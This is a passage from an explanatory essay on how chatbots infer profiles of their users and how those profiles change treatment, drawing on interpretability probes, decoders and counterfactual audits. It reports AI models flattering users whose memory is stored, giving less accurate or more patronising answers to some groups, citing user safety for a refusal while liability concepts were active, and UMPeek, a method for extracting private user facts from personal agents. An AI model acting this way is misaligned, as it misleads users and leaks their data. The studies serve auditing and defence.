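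The model's behavior without steering is less clear. Chen and colleagues steered it at ten layers until the answer was complete, and the model might never reach such a state by itself. The Hawaii test shows how Llama answers when researchers set the user's status to low, but not whether Llama would have inferred low status from the conversation.

The case of the man who got dress suggestions is better evidence on this point, because the display matched the suggestions before anyone had used the controls. But it is only an anecdote, and the same words in his messages could have produced both the display's reading and the suggestions.

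### Profiles built from stereotypes

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, had already designed an experiment that avoids much of the problem. They objected that TalkTuner's synthetic users mostly revealed their attributes through stereotypes, which made it impossible to isolate the effect of stereotypes on the model's profile of the user. They controlled the users' attributes and the stereotypes separately in their 14,000 conversations.

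Each conversation began with an introduction that either named the user's group or gave no personal information. Six rounds of small requests followed, about food, drinks, hobbies or teasing by friends, with either neutral items, such as bread, or stereotypical ones, such as miso soup. The researchers trained their probes on the introductions alone and included a "no information" category. The training data therefore never paired miso soup with a group label, and a word-counting classifier trained on the same introductions would have had almost no basis for classifying the later requests.

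The profiles still shifted. With Google's Gemma 2 9B, the probe's predictions that the user was Asian rose from 7.4 per cent in neutral conversations to 98.8 per cent in conversations with stereotypically Asian items. With Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, they rose from zero to 24.6 per cent. The profiles shifted less with the third model, OLMo 2 7B.

The models rarely revealed these assumptions when asked directly, naming the stereotyped group in at most 2 per cent of answers to "What is my race?" and similar questions from the simulated user. Indirect requests sometimes revealed more. After a conversation that mentioned stereotypically Asian items, Llama wrote a story about the user's visit to a festival of "my culture", with Korean street food and K-pop.

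Stating one's identity helped, but not always. When users stated their gender and then discussed interests associated with another, the probe on Llama assigned the wrong gender up to 38.6 per cent of the time. Gemma also mentioned the stereotyped gender 7.8 to 26.3 percentage points more often in its answers to indirect questions.

This is stronger evidence for an inferred profile than TalkTuner's accuracy scores, because the link between the soup and the group must have come from the models. But the probes aren't fully reliable. In neutral conversations about topics such as bread and water, the readings for Llama and Gemma drifted towards "child". Either the models have an odd default or the probes misread longer conversations. In either case, a dashboard would show adults this drift.

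Neplenbroek and colleagues also tried to correct the profiles by steering the models' activations. Steering towards the identity the user had stated worked well. Steering towards "no information" mostly failed, and the answers to indirect questions then mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

### Checking a reading against behaviour

If a dashboard lists a man as female while the chatbot recommends dresses to him, it correctly reports what the model assumes, even though a comparison with his actual gender would count the reading as an error. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI research lab Transluce, bases its method on this distinction.

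They use the model's *revealed belief* as their standard, meaning the assumptions about the user that its answers depend on. For example, someone might mention the Eiffel Tower and then ask for the exchange rate with the US dollar. If the model gives the rate for the euro, it has treated the user as French. To measure such beliefs at scale, the team asks the model follow-up questions and has another language model judge which assumptions each answer depends on.

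A reading of the profile then has to pass two tests. It must match the revealed belief (*consistency*), and changing the activations so that the reading changes must also change the model's behaviour (*control*).

The readings come from a decoder, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations in ordinary language. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, introduced this approach because a probe can return only a number or a single word. Choi and colleagues trained their decoder for Llama 3.1 8B in four steps:

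1. They wrote hidden instructions that describe a user, such as one who exercises a few times a month, and paired them with questions such as how many calories to eat per day.
2. They kept only the pairs in which Llama's answer fitted the description, which left about 79,000 of 399,000.
3. They recorded Llama's activations over the user's question but not over the description, so that the decoder couldn't simply copy it.
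4. They fed these activations into a copy of Llama, together with a question about what the model assumes, and trained the copy to give the right answer.

The training data covered 74 attributes, and the team held back six more, including gender and age group, for testing. The decoder worked fairly well on attributes it wasn't trained on, whereas linear probes need new training for each one.

The hardest test used PRISM, a collection of real chatbot conversations whose human participants had filled in a survey about themselves. The decoder's reading matched the person's true gender 61 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent when the researchers asked Llama directly. The decoder matched Llama's revealed belief 73 per cent of the time. It therefore reads the model's assumptions more accurately than the user's true gender, which is what a user inspecting the profile would want.

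These numbers cover only conversations in which two different test requests, for a Wikipedia-style infobox and an obituary of the user, revealed the same gender. The team gives no score for always guessing the more common gender, so it's hard to tell how much better than guessing 61 or 73 per cent is. They compared the decoder with linear probes and direct questions but not with a classifier that uses only the wording, so Garg's objection could apply here too.

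Choi and colleagues had trouble finding fair test questions. When asked to write a story about the user, Llama almost always made the main character female, whatever the conversation had been about. For the other attributes in PRISM, and for the larger Llama 3.1 70B, they found no test questions without a heavy bias, so they could only compare the decoder's readings with the survey answers. For the larger model, the decoder got the person's gender right 47 per cent of the time, compared with 26 or 6 per cent for asking the model directly, depending on the form of the question. The researchers suggest that direct questions may become less reliable as models become more capable.

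In the control test, the researchers adjusted the activations in 20 small steps until the decoder gave a different answer, for instance Lebanon instead of Switzerland as the user's country, and then let Llama respond from the adjusted activations. Llama's behaviour usually changed to match when the decoder read all of its layers, but changed much less when the decoder read only a middle layer, even though that version was about as good at reading Llama's assumptions. On a dashboard built with the middle-layer version, a user could correct a label and see it change while the chatbot kept treating them much as before.

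In another experiment, the team found small groups of neurons (individual units inside Llama) that influence which country it assigns to a user. They turned up the 14 neurons linked to France while Llama processed self-descriptions from users it associated with other countries. Llama's answers moved towards France, and so did the decoder's readings, though nobody had trained the decoder on such changes. Because the text had stayed the same, this makes it less likely that the decoder only repeats clues from the text.

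Choi and colleagues acknowledge that passing both tests doesn't guarantee they have found the model's "true" representation of the user, which may not be well defined. For a user, a reading that reliably predicts how the assistant will behave would be good enough. It's still uncertain how widely such decoders work. *Activation Oracles* (2025) points out that researchers had trained the user-belief decoder narrowly and tested it only on similar tasks, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, lists generalisation among LatentQA's open technical problems.

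### Readings that a person can trace

A decoder is also a language model, so its answers are about as opaque as those of the model it reads. If it reports that the assistant assumes Daniel is a student, he can't see what the report is based on. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) tried to fix this in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, another Transluce project, by forcing the information through a narrow channel.

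The system's encoder has a dictionary of 32,768 learned concepts and keeps only the 16 most active for each token. Its decoder answers questions from these concepts alone. Because the encoder doesn't receive the question, it can't select concepts to suit a particular answer. After enough training, the system read gender and age about as accurately as a LatentQA decoder with access to the full activations.

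Each answer now comes with a short list of concepts that a person can check, but some are strange. In one example, a user asks about signs of a hormonal imbalance, and a hidden instruction has indicated that he is male. The relevant concepts include one labelled as the name "Jeff" and another as the name "Luis". A program writes these labels automatically, so the real concepts may be broader than their labels. Still, a user who found "Jeff" as the basis for his profile wouldn't learn much from it.

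The same system sometimes detected more than demographics. When the model refused a harmful request, it typically cited the user's safety, but the decoder's output mentioned legal liability, and concepts related to liability were in fact active. Legal liability is closer to a criterion than a label such as "male" is, but this doesn't prove that liability caused the refusal.

### A mirror for everyday users

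Very few of these methods have reached ordinary users. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) lists 11 interfaces for looking inside AI models and classifies only three as designed for lay people. Two of those display the chatbot's own traits, such as how flattering it is likely to be. Only the third, TalkTuner, shows what the model assumes about the user.

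They propose a successor called Latent Mirror. In their example, a user wonders why an assistant keeps suggesting low-sodium recipes and shorter walking routes. Latent Mirror would search the user's history and the model's activations and suggest that the model has inferred a chronic health condition from a symptom the user once mentioned in passing. The user could then suppress that assumption and compare the new suggestions with the old ones.

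Nobody has built Latent Mirror, and its designers call it speculative. It would also have the weaknesses of the methods it relies on. The designers warn that a program that translates activations into words may invent a description, and that steering can affect unrelated behaviour. An invented description would do particular harm here, because a user might believe that an assistant had detected an illness.

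Any such tool needs access to activations. The studies above used open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, which researchers can download and run themselves. People who use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini receive only text, so the provider would have to supply such a display, and outsiders would find it hard to check.

Someone also has to decide which attributes to look for. TalkTuner covers four, none of which would show that a model assumes Daniel is easily discouraged. A decoder could answer a question about that assumption, but only if Daniel or the provider thought to ask, and nobody has shown that the answer would be accurate for such a trait. Seven of TalkTuner's participants worried about their privacy even with only four attributes displayed. If a provider saved every reading, an assumption that had affected a single answer would stay on record and could also be used to target advertising.

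Even a perfect display of the model's assumptions would not reveal the criterion. If Daniel's screen showed "easily discouraged: 85 per cent", he would know an input to f but not what f does with it, just as if he had read the same entry on a memory page. Huang, Yeh and colleagues similarly point out that a model screening job applicants can detect a candidate's background without using it in the recommendation.

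A user who saw the label "low socioeconomic status" would not expect the model to plan a shorter holiday because of it. The man who had asked for ten days in the Maldives found out that it did by changing the setting and comparing the two itineraries.

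## Testing how treatment changes with the user

Researchers call this kind of comparison a counterfactual test. The tester keeps the request fixed, changes only the user information and compares the responses. This doesn't require access to weights or activations, because the test detects a criterion by its effect on the responses. If Daniel's assistant judges the same bakery plan more favorably when it has his history, the history affects the verdict, whatever reason the assistant gives.

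### Comparing distributions

A language model picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. In the formula response = f(request, profile), f therefore gives a distribution, meaning all the possible responses with a probability for each, and any single answer is one draw from it. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, treat a change of input as a choice between two hypotheses. For a request q and two versions of the user information, u and u′, these are:

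H₀: D(q, u) = D(q, u′)

H₁: D(q, u) ≠ D(q, u′)

D is the distribution of responses. If H₀ is true, the user information makes no difference to this request. Daniel cares mainly about one feature of the answer, whether the assistant softened its verdict, so he can measure the effect as a difference between two probabilities:

Δ = P(softened | q, u) − P(softened | q, u′)

One soft answer with Daniel's history and one blunt answer without it are weak evidence that the assistant applies a criterion based on that history. If the assistant softens its verdict in 50 per cent of runs with the history and 30 per cent without it, comparing one run of each kind will show this contrast 35 per cent of the time (0.5 × 0.7). If the history has no effect and the assistant softens 40 per cent of all verdicts, the same comparison will still show the contrast 24 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.6).

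Rauba and colleagues developed a test for answers that can differ in many ways. It draws k answers to each version of the prompt, turns each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, and calculates how similar the answers are in pairs. Pairs from the same prompt show the ordinary variation between runs. Pairs that combine one answer from each prompt show that variation plus any effect of the change. The program measures how much these two sets of similarities differ. It then shuffles all 2k answers into two random groups, measures again, and repeats this B times. If c of the random splits differ at least as much as the real one, then

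p = (1 + c) / (1 + B)

If 19 of 999 shuffles produce a difference at least as large as the observed one, p is 0.02, so chance alone would rarely produce such a difference. The test detects only differences in the chosen measure of meaning. Someone still has to read the answers to find out whether the assistant became kinder, briefer or less accurate.

### Changing only one thing

Even a hundred answers to Ruth and a hundred to Daniel wouldn't show that the job rejections made the difference, because the two histories differ in many other ways. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), an audit of six models' advice on quitting smoking, has the same problem. Self-described experts received fewer facts than self-described novices, but the two groups also differed in occupation and smoking history, so the researchers decline to attribute the gap to expertise alone.

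*Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) examines whether AI agents respond differently to a user whose profile mentions a mental health condition. As a control, the researchers also tested three of the models with the mental health condition replaced by "a chronic health condition" or "a physical disability" in the same sentence. This lets them distinguish a reaction to mental health in particular from a reaction to any added personal detail.

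The problem is harder with race and gender, which people can signal in many ways. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, ran 14.8 million prompts asking for health, salary or legal advice. They chose questions whose correct answers don't depend on race or gender, then signalled the user's group in four ways:

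- a first name in the assistant's memory
- an explicit label in memory, such as "User is a Black male"
- earlier conversations by a real member of the group
- a version of the request in African American Vernacular English (used for race only)

The format for names came from OpenAI's 2024 study of first-person fairness, an early test of whether a chatbot's answers change with the user's name.

Tonneau and colleagues measured how much each cue changed the answers from those given without it. The changes were almost identical for Black and White users signalled by the same cue, with an average correlation of 0.98. When different cues signalled the same group, the correlation was only 0.66. The form of the cue therefore mattered more than the group it signalled. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, the racial group that got the more favourable outcome clearly differed between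 at least two cues.

Some of the results suggest a criterion based on an inferred profile. GPT-5.2's salary suggestions differed by about $1,240 depending on the race the model inferred when asked, while the race the researchers meant to signal had no significant effect of its own. OLMo 2, by contrast, never identified the writers of the dialect prompts as Black, yet its answers differed more between dialect and standard English than those of either other model. Wording can apparently change the treatment without the model assigning the user to a group, although Tonneau and colleagues acknowledge that asking a model what it infers is an unreliable check.

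If Daniel writes "this is probably a stupid idea, but", the assistant could be judging his idea more gently because of that phrase, not because it assumes he is easily discouraged. He would get the same gentle answer either way, but editing his profile would help only if the assistant were making that assumption.

### Memory and agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user too readily. *PersistBench* (2026) defines a form caused by memory, in which a stored belief or attribute pulls an answer towards the user's views when the question calls for a neutral, factual reply. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) points out that this can happen even if the user doesn't repeat the belief, so the current conversation may contain no sign of that belief.

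Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested the effect with real conversation histories. For two weeks, 38 American college students used a study chatbot for whatever they would normally ask an AI, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from posts on a Reddit forum, where the community had decided that each poster was in the wrong. A response counted as sycophantic only if it never suggested that the user had done anything wrong.

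Each model answered with no history, with a student's full chat history, and with a memory profile condensed from that history. The last two columns show the estimated change in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic without history | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
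| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |

As a control, the researchers replaced the student's history with an equally long series of machine-written conversations on factual and writing tasks, which contained nothing about the user. Sycophancy still rose by 5 points for GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. For GPT-4.1 Mini, this accounts for the whole effect of the real history. Some of what looks like adaptation to a person may therefore be a reaction to any long conversation.

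Length is less likely to explain the effect of the memory profiles, which were condensed versions of the same history. However, the prompt that supplied them also told the model to personalise its answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the facts about the user. Consistent with this, sycophancy didn't vary significantly with the student's gender or politics, or with how well the model had guessed their personality. The experiment is good evidence that a memory feature can make a model less willing to tell people they are wrong, but much weaker evidence that the model applies a separate standard to each person.

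In a second task, treatment did depend on the profile. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini explained policies on topics such as immigration and taxes, and the students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views. Adding the chat history made no significant difference on average. But the better a model had inferred a student's politics, the closer its explanations came to that student's views.

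The users were students, and the memory profiles came from a simple research method because the developers' programming interfaces don't give access to the memory features of commercial assistants. The five models are no longer the newest, and the latest of them, GPT-5.1, was the only one that neither kind of user history affected.

### Kinder words or a kinder verdict

Cahyono's example of a stored instruction to use gentle language does not show whether the instruction would change only the wording of an answer or also its judgement. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) measured the two separately. Kelley and Riedl gave nine models the same questions with and without a randomly chosen description of the user, including details such as age, education and personality. Another model then compared the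 answers for emotional validation and hedging, and for how readily the nine models accepted the user's position.

Personalised answers were generally warmer and more hedged, and in some situations but not others they were also more compliant. When users asked for personal advice, the models more often challenged the users' framing of the problem. On dilemmas from the same Reddit forum that Jain and colleagues used, the models became warmer but no more likely to accept the user's framing or excuse the user. In debates, they became more open to the opponent's position. In a longer test, one model defended a claim over ten rounds and abandoned it significantly more often when its opponent argued from personal experience.

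The two studies seem to disagree about the Reddit dilemmas, possibly because Kelley and Riedl didn't tell the models what to do with the description, whereas Jain and colleagues' memory profiles came with an instruction to personalise. This is only a guess, since the studies also used different models and different kinds of user information. If it's right, a short instruction that the provider writes and Daniel can't see could determine whether his history affects only the tone or also the verdict.

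In Tan, Phalen and Demszky's *Marked Pedagogies* (2026), the closest of these studies to Daniel's situation, models gave feedback on 600 essays by 13- and 14-year-olds. The prompt asked each model to act as an English teacher, and some versions added a sentence about the student. The models wrote enthusiastic, collaborative comments, such as "I love this example!", when told the student was unmotivated, and criticized the same essays more directly when told the student was motivated. They also gave more praise and less constructive criticism to students labelled Black, Hispanic, Asian, female or learning-disabled. Students described as not meeting the class's academic standards got the reverse, with brief, disapproving comments about errors.

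The researchers listed the 20 words most typical of the feedback for each label and counted how often the models used them. Without any label, words from the "unmotivated" list made up 5.8 per cent of the feedback, after the researchers removed common words and words about the essay topics. With the label, that share rose by 4.3 percentage points, an increase of 74 per cent. Some of that increase comes from the method itself, because the team picked the words from the same feedback in which it counted them. The contrast in the comments is more convincing than the exact percentage.

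First names associated with a race or gender had smaller and less consistent effects than explicit labels. This fits Tonneau and colleagues' finding that cues aren't interchangeable. The essay study tested four models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, all of which are now old.

### Accuracy, warnings and refusals

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) reported that models answered less accurately for people with less education or weaker English, and that Claude withheld information more often from less educated users.

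Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Personalization Trap*, later tested how accurately 15 models answered questions with user profiles in memory. They used a standard test of emotional understanding, with questions such as how Kevin would most likely feel about an unexpected promotion (the correct answer is joy). Kevin isn't the user, so the user's circumstances shouldn't matter. Nine human reviewers had checked the questions, and the researchers removed those whose answers might reasonably depend on background. They then wrote an advantaged and a disadvantaged version of each of 30 user profiles.

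| Model | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9% | 80.1% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9% | 81.6% | 76.6% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.9% | 64.9% | 62.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6% | 58.7% | 65.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.6% | 69.9% | 69.5% |

Six models were significantly more accurate with advantaged profiles, while Qwen2.5 7B was more accurate with disadvantaged ones. For Claude and Llama, though, adding either profile lowered accuracy by far more than the difference between the two. The researchers read the written reasoning behind wrong answers and found that most models had brought details of the user's life into their answers to questions about somebody else. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) describes a related problem, in which personalised models sometimes answered factual questions to fit the user's history instead of the truth.

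A difference in treatment can also be reasonable. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) put the same mental health cases to 41 models in the voice of a patient, a caregiver or a clinician. The models recommended consulting a professional in 95 per cent of answers to patients and caregivers and in 66 per cent of answers to clinicians. That advice is often redundant for a clinician, who is already a professional. The test shows that the models treat the groups differently, but whether they should is a separate judgement.

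Evidence on refusals is harder to generalise. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) studied how often models wrongly refuse harmless requests when a prompt assigns them a persona, and warns that earlier studies might have reached very different results with another task or model. The models adopted these personas themselves, so the study did not test how they respond to real users. ChatGPT's age prediction is the best-documented example of an inferred profile restricting what real people can get.

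### Age prediction in ChatGPT

The novelist whom ChatGPT misclassifies as a teenager has unusually good information about how it treats her, because she can see her age category and look up the kinds of signals and restrictions involved. If a new prediction moves her account into the teen category, OpenAI also emails her and prompts her to verify her age. Once she does, OpenAI stops predicting her age.

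Neither OpenAI's help page nor its January 2026 announcement gives the weight of any signal, the probability at which an account is classified as a teenager's, or how often the classifier is wrong. Neither offers users the reasons for their own classification. OpenAI does provide an email address for questions and objections.

Keeping the exact weights secret is easy to defend, since a teenager who knew them could try to avoid detection. Publishing error rates would give teenagers little help in passing as adults, but it would help adults estimate how many flagged accounts are flagged by mistake. Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 accounts belong to adults, and that the classifier catches 90 of the 100 teenagers but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the adults. One in three flagged accounts (45 of 135) would then belong to an adult. These numbers are invented, because OpenAI hasn't published the real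 ones.

OpenAI's stated policy makes such errors more likely. When OpenAI isn't confident about a person's age or has incomplete information, it applies the safer experience by default. This protects more teenagers but also restricts more adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported complaints from adults stuck with the restrictions, some of whom objected to sending a selfie to have them lifted. The article doesn't estimate how many people this affected.

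The novelist could test what the teen category changes by sending ChatGPT the same requests before and after Persona confirms her age and comparing what it refuses. This would not show why the system had put her in that category. To find that out, she would have to vary signals such as the age of the account or the hours at which she writes, and see whether the age prediction changed. She would need several accounts and probably months.

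### Can one user run the test?

Daniel has no age category to change, but he may be able to turn his history on and off. If his assistant offers temporary chats both with and without personalisation, he can send the bakery plan in both kinds. Since temporary chats don't normally add to memory, one trial shouldn't influence the next.

The number of chats he needs depends on the size of the effect. A standard formula for comparing two rates, p₁ and p₂, gives the number of runs in each condition:

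n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p̄ is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 per cent, so if the history has no effect, Daniel has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it does. The 0.84 sets the power at 80 per cent, his chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size. For softened verdicts in 30 per cent of runs without his history and 50 per cent with it, p̄ is 0.4 and the formula becomes

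n = [1.96 × 0.693 + 0.84 × 0.678]² / 0.2² ≈ 93

He would need about 93 chats of each kind, or 186 altogether. He would need only 19 of each to detect a change as large as the one the memory profile produced in Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 30 to about 75 per cent. He would need more than 9,000 to detect the 2-point change that Jain and colleagues estimated for Claude Sonnet 4 with full histories.

Deciding whether a verdict has been softened also takes judgement, and Daniel already suspects that the assistant goes easy on him, so a friend should grade the answers without knowing which kind of chat produced them. Daniel should also decide in advance what to count. If he checks 20 features of the answers at the 5 per cent level, he can expect about one apparent difference by chance.

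Even a clear result would show only that some part of his personalisation matters, which might be the rejections, a custom instruction or a note that he likes short answers. To isolate the effect of the rejections, he would have to remove every stored trace of them and leave everything else unchanged. He also can't switch off account-level classifiers or the safety uses of his personal context.

Researchers can run more trials than Daniel, but they have less access to personal histories. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, from outside. The researchers entered 720 prompts by hand and got more unsure and incorrect answers to those in minoritised dialects. They then built an imitation of Rufus from GPT-4o-mini and a possible version of its hidden instructions, and found the same pattern in an automated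 test with 1,620 prompts. But an imitation without the assistant's memory of Daniel wouldn't show how the real assistant treats him. His provider has both the memory and the model, and could run 186 trials in the background.

### When somebody else runs the test

An assistant's choices can also reveal its user's profile to other people. In September 2026, Li and colleagues showed this with personal agents, assistants that deal with businesses and collaborators on a user's behalf. Their method, UMPeek, uses only ordinary requests and no questions about what the agent remembers.

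For example, an outsider asks for a restaurant recommendation without mentioning diet, and the agent picks vegetarian places. The outsider repeats the request to see whether the choice happened by chance, then asks the agent to arrange catering. If it chooses vegetarian food again, the agent's user is probably vegetarian. UMPeek keeps a conclusion only if several choices support it and none contradicts it. It recovered private information more successfully than earlier attacks from agents whose records and stored profiles the outsider could not see.

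Daniel would use the same logic to learn how his history affects his treatment, but he knows his history and wants to find the criterion. The outsider guesses how the agent would act on a given fact, then infers the fact from the agent's behaviour. Hiding the profile doesn't prevent this as long as the agent acts on it. Li and colleagues found that defences that filtered individual responses still let much of the information through. Stronger controls that took earlier requests into account reduced the leak but made the agent worse at personalised tasks.

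## Why one history fits many criteria

UMPeek infers a fact about a user from the choices the user's agent makes. Personalisation often involves a similar inference, from a user's past choices to a rule that predicts what the user will like next. If Daniel kept picking the kinder of two replies, his assistant might adopt the rule "be gentle with Daniel", and the provider could show that rule on a settings page. But other rules usually fit the same choices equally well, and they can lead to different treatment later.

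### Building a personal model

A user's history can contain choices between replies, ratings such as a thumbs-up, or only chats, in which thanks and complaints suggest what the user liked. Developers can use this history to train a reward model, which scores possible replies by how much a person is likely to prefer them. Early methods trained one reward model for all users. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) explains that if one user prefers formal replies and another prefers casual ones, a shared model gives both kinds about the same score and suits neither user.

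Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues (2025), in *FaST*, train a separate model for each user, in steps that are fairly easy to follow. Every user answers the same questionnaire of fewer than 100 questions by picking a favourite from several replies. GPT-4o reads the questionnaire without seeing anyone's picks and proposes 20 features on which the replies differ, such as humour. A small language model scores each reply on each feature from 1 to 5. Training then finds 20 weights for each user that make the replies they picked score higher than the others:

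R(q, r) = λ₁φ₁(q, r) + λ₂φ₂(q, r) + … + λ₂₀φ₂₀(q, r)

Here q is the question, r is a reply, the φ's are the reply's feature scores and the λ's are the user's weights. In the last step, a language model writes several replies to each question, the reward model ranks them, and further training makes the language model more likely to write replies like the top-ranked ones.

A person can read the 20 weights. A large positive weight on humour means that the reward model scores funny replies higher for this user. But after the last step, that preference is spread across the language model's parameters, where nobody can look it up. The experiments also didn't test the method on real people, because GPT-4o chose on behalf of fantasy characters and eight simulated users.

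Other methods don't use named features. In LoRe, a language model turns each reply into a long list of numbers, and training finds a few directions in those numbers that all users share. Each user then gets one weight per direction, so their whole history may be reduced to eight numbers. Google's USER-LLM represents each user as vectors.

These are research methods, whereas the memory systems that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe to users work mostly with text. But a model with Daniel's old chats in its prompt must also generalise from them to a new request, so the same problem arises.

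### Several criteria, one history

The argument has four steps:

1. A history is finite, and some features of the replies in it occur together.
2. Several criteria therefore fit the history equally well.
3. Those criteria disagree about new cases.
4. The history alone therefore can't justify naming one of them as the user's standard.

The Bradley-Terry model, which many reward models use, makes this easy to check. It gives the probability that someone prefers reply A to reply B as

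P(A preferred to B) = σ(w·(x_A − x_B))

where σ is the function that turned a probe's sum into a probability, x lists a reply's features and w lists the user's weights. Suppose that there are only two features, gentleness and shortness, and that each is either 0 or 1. Daniel has made ten choices, and every time the reply he preferred was both gentler and shorter. The difference x_A − x_B is then (1, 1) for all ten. Next, the assistant has to choose between a gentle long reply and a harsh short one, for which the difference is (1, −1).

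| Weights (gentle, short) | Probability of each past choice | Probability that Daniel prefers the gentle long reply |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| (0, 2) | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| (1, 1) | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| (3, −1) | 0.88 | 0.98 |

The first row describes a man who wants gentleness and doesn't care about length. The second describes one who wants short replies and doesn't mind harshness. The last describes someone who dislikes short replies, although he picked one every time. Each row gives all ten choices a combined probability of 0.28 (0.88 to the tenth power), so the history gives no reason to prefer any row over the others. A thousand more choices of the same kind wouldn't distinguish the rows either, because the probability depends only on the sum of the two weights.

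The more features a model uses, the more sets of weights can fit the same choices. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) represents each reply by 4,096 numbers. If a model had a separate weight for each number, 100 choices could constrain the weights in at most 100 directions. The weights could change in at least 3,996 other directions without altering the probability of any past choice. This is one reason to use 20 features or eight shared directions instead, although even 20 features can occur together.

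### High accuracy on the wrong feature

Developers normally check a model on examples kept out of training. That check can't separate gentleness from shortness if the two also occur together in the test examples.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, showed this with simulated robots. They trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons between pairs of robot movements, then trained robots to maximize the learned reward. One task was to bring a spoon to a patient's mouth. In nearly all the examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so "reduce the distance to the mouth" and "keep moving the spoon towards the back of the head" fitted them about equally well. The reward model learned the second rule, and the robot tried to carry the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

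| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Robot's success with learned reward | Robot's success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The learned reward models also scored the failing robots' behaviour above that of the robots trained on the true reward. An assistant's replies are much harder to describe than a spoon's position, so these numbers don't apply to assistants, but the mechanism could. An assistant trained to maximise "what Daniel likes" may produce replies unlike any he has rated, and these are the replies on which the candidate criteria differ.

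### Equally accurate models that disagree

Statisticians have long known that different models can fit the same data about equally well. Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. He asked how anyone could tell which model's explanation was correct.

In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) compared models that predict whether defendants in the United States will reoffend. A model 1 per cent less accurate than the best one gave the opposite prediction for more than 17 per cent of people. For 44 per cent, at least one model that was nearly as accurate contradicted the best one, so their predictions depended on which model the developers chose.

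The more accurate two models are, the less often they can disagree. If they predict different choices between the same two replies, one of them must be wrong, so two models that are each wrong 24 per cent of the time can disagree in at most 48 per cent of cases. Models that predict personal taste make enough errors that they could disagree often. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best frontier model tested, Gemini 3 Flash, didn't exceed 76 per cent accuracy in any domain, though newer models may do better.

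Somebody also has to decide when two models count as equally good. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) treats the permitted gap in accuracy as a choice that depends on the application. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes the resulting problem with a phrase from earlier research, "crisis of justifiability". If one model refuses a loan that an equally accurate one would approve, the applicant may have grounds to question the decision. Daniel's softened verdict matters less than a loan, but he could object in the same way, because he might have learned about the subscriber problem from a model that fitted his history just as well.

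### Choices that don't show what someone wants

So far, the example has assumed that Daniel picks the replies he wants. He might instead pick the comforting reply in the evening and wish the next morning that he had read the blunt one.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, use the analogy of a party guest who finishes a bowl of potato chips. A host who refills the bowl may please the guest or make it harder for them to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues model a social media user as two selves, an impulsive one that reacts to the current item and a thoughtful one that considers the whole visit. They treat the thoughtful self's preferences as the person's real ones. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes on to the next item automatically. Otherwise, the thoughtful self decides whether to leave.

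Suppose each item has an 80 per cent chance of appealing to the impulsive self. After the thoughtful self wants to stop, the user will still see four more items on average (0.8 / 0.2). At 90 per cent, the average is nine. The platform records a longer visit in both cases, and if it takes length as a sign of enjoyment, it will supply more of the same. In the model, this happens even to a platform that cares only about its users' welfare. The model is theoretical and concerns social media, but an assistant that learns from thumbs-up ratings could make the same mistake with praise.

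Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more general result. They split a person into a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions and includes every bias and bad habit. The observed behaviour π is the result of both:

p(R) = π

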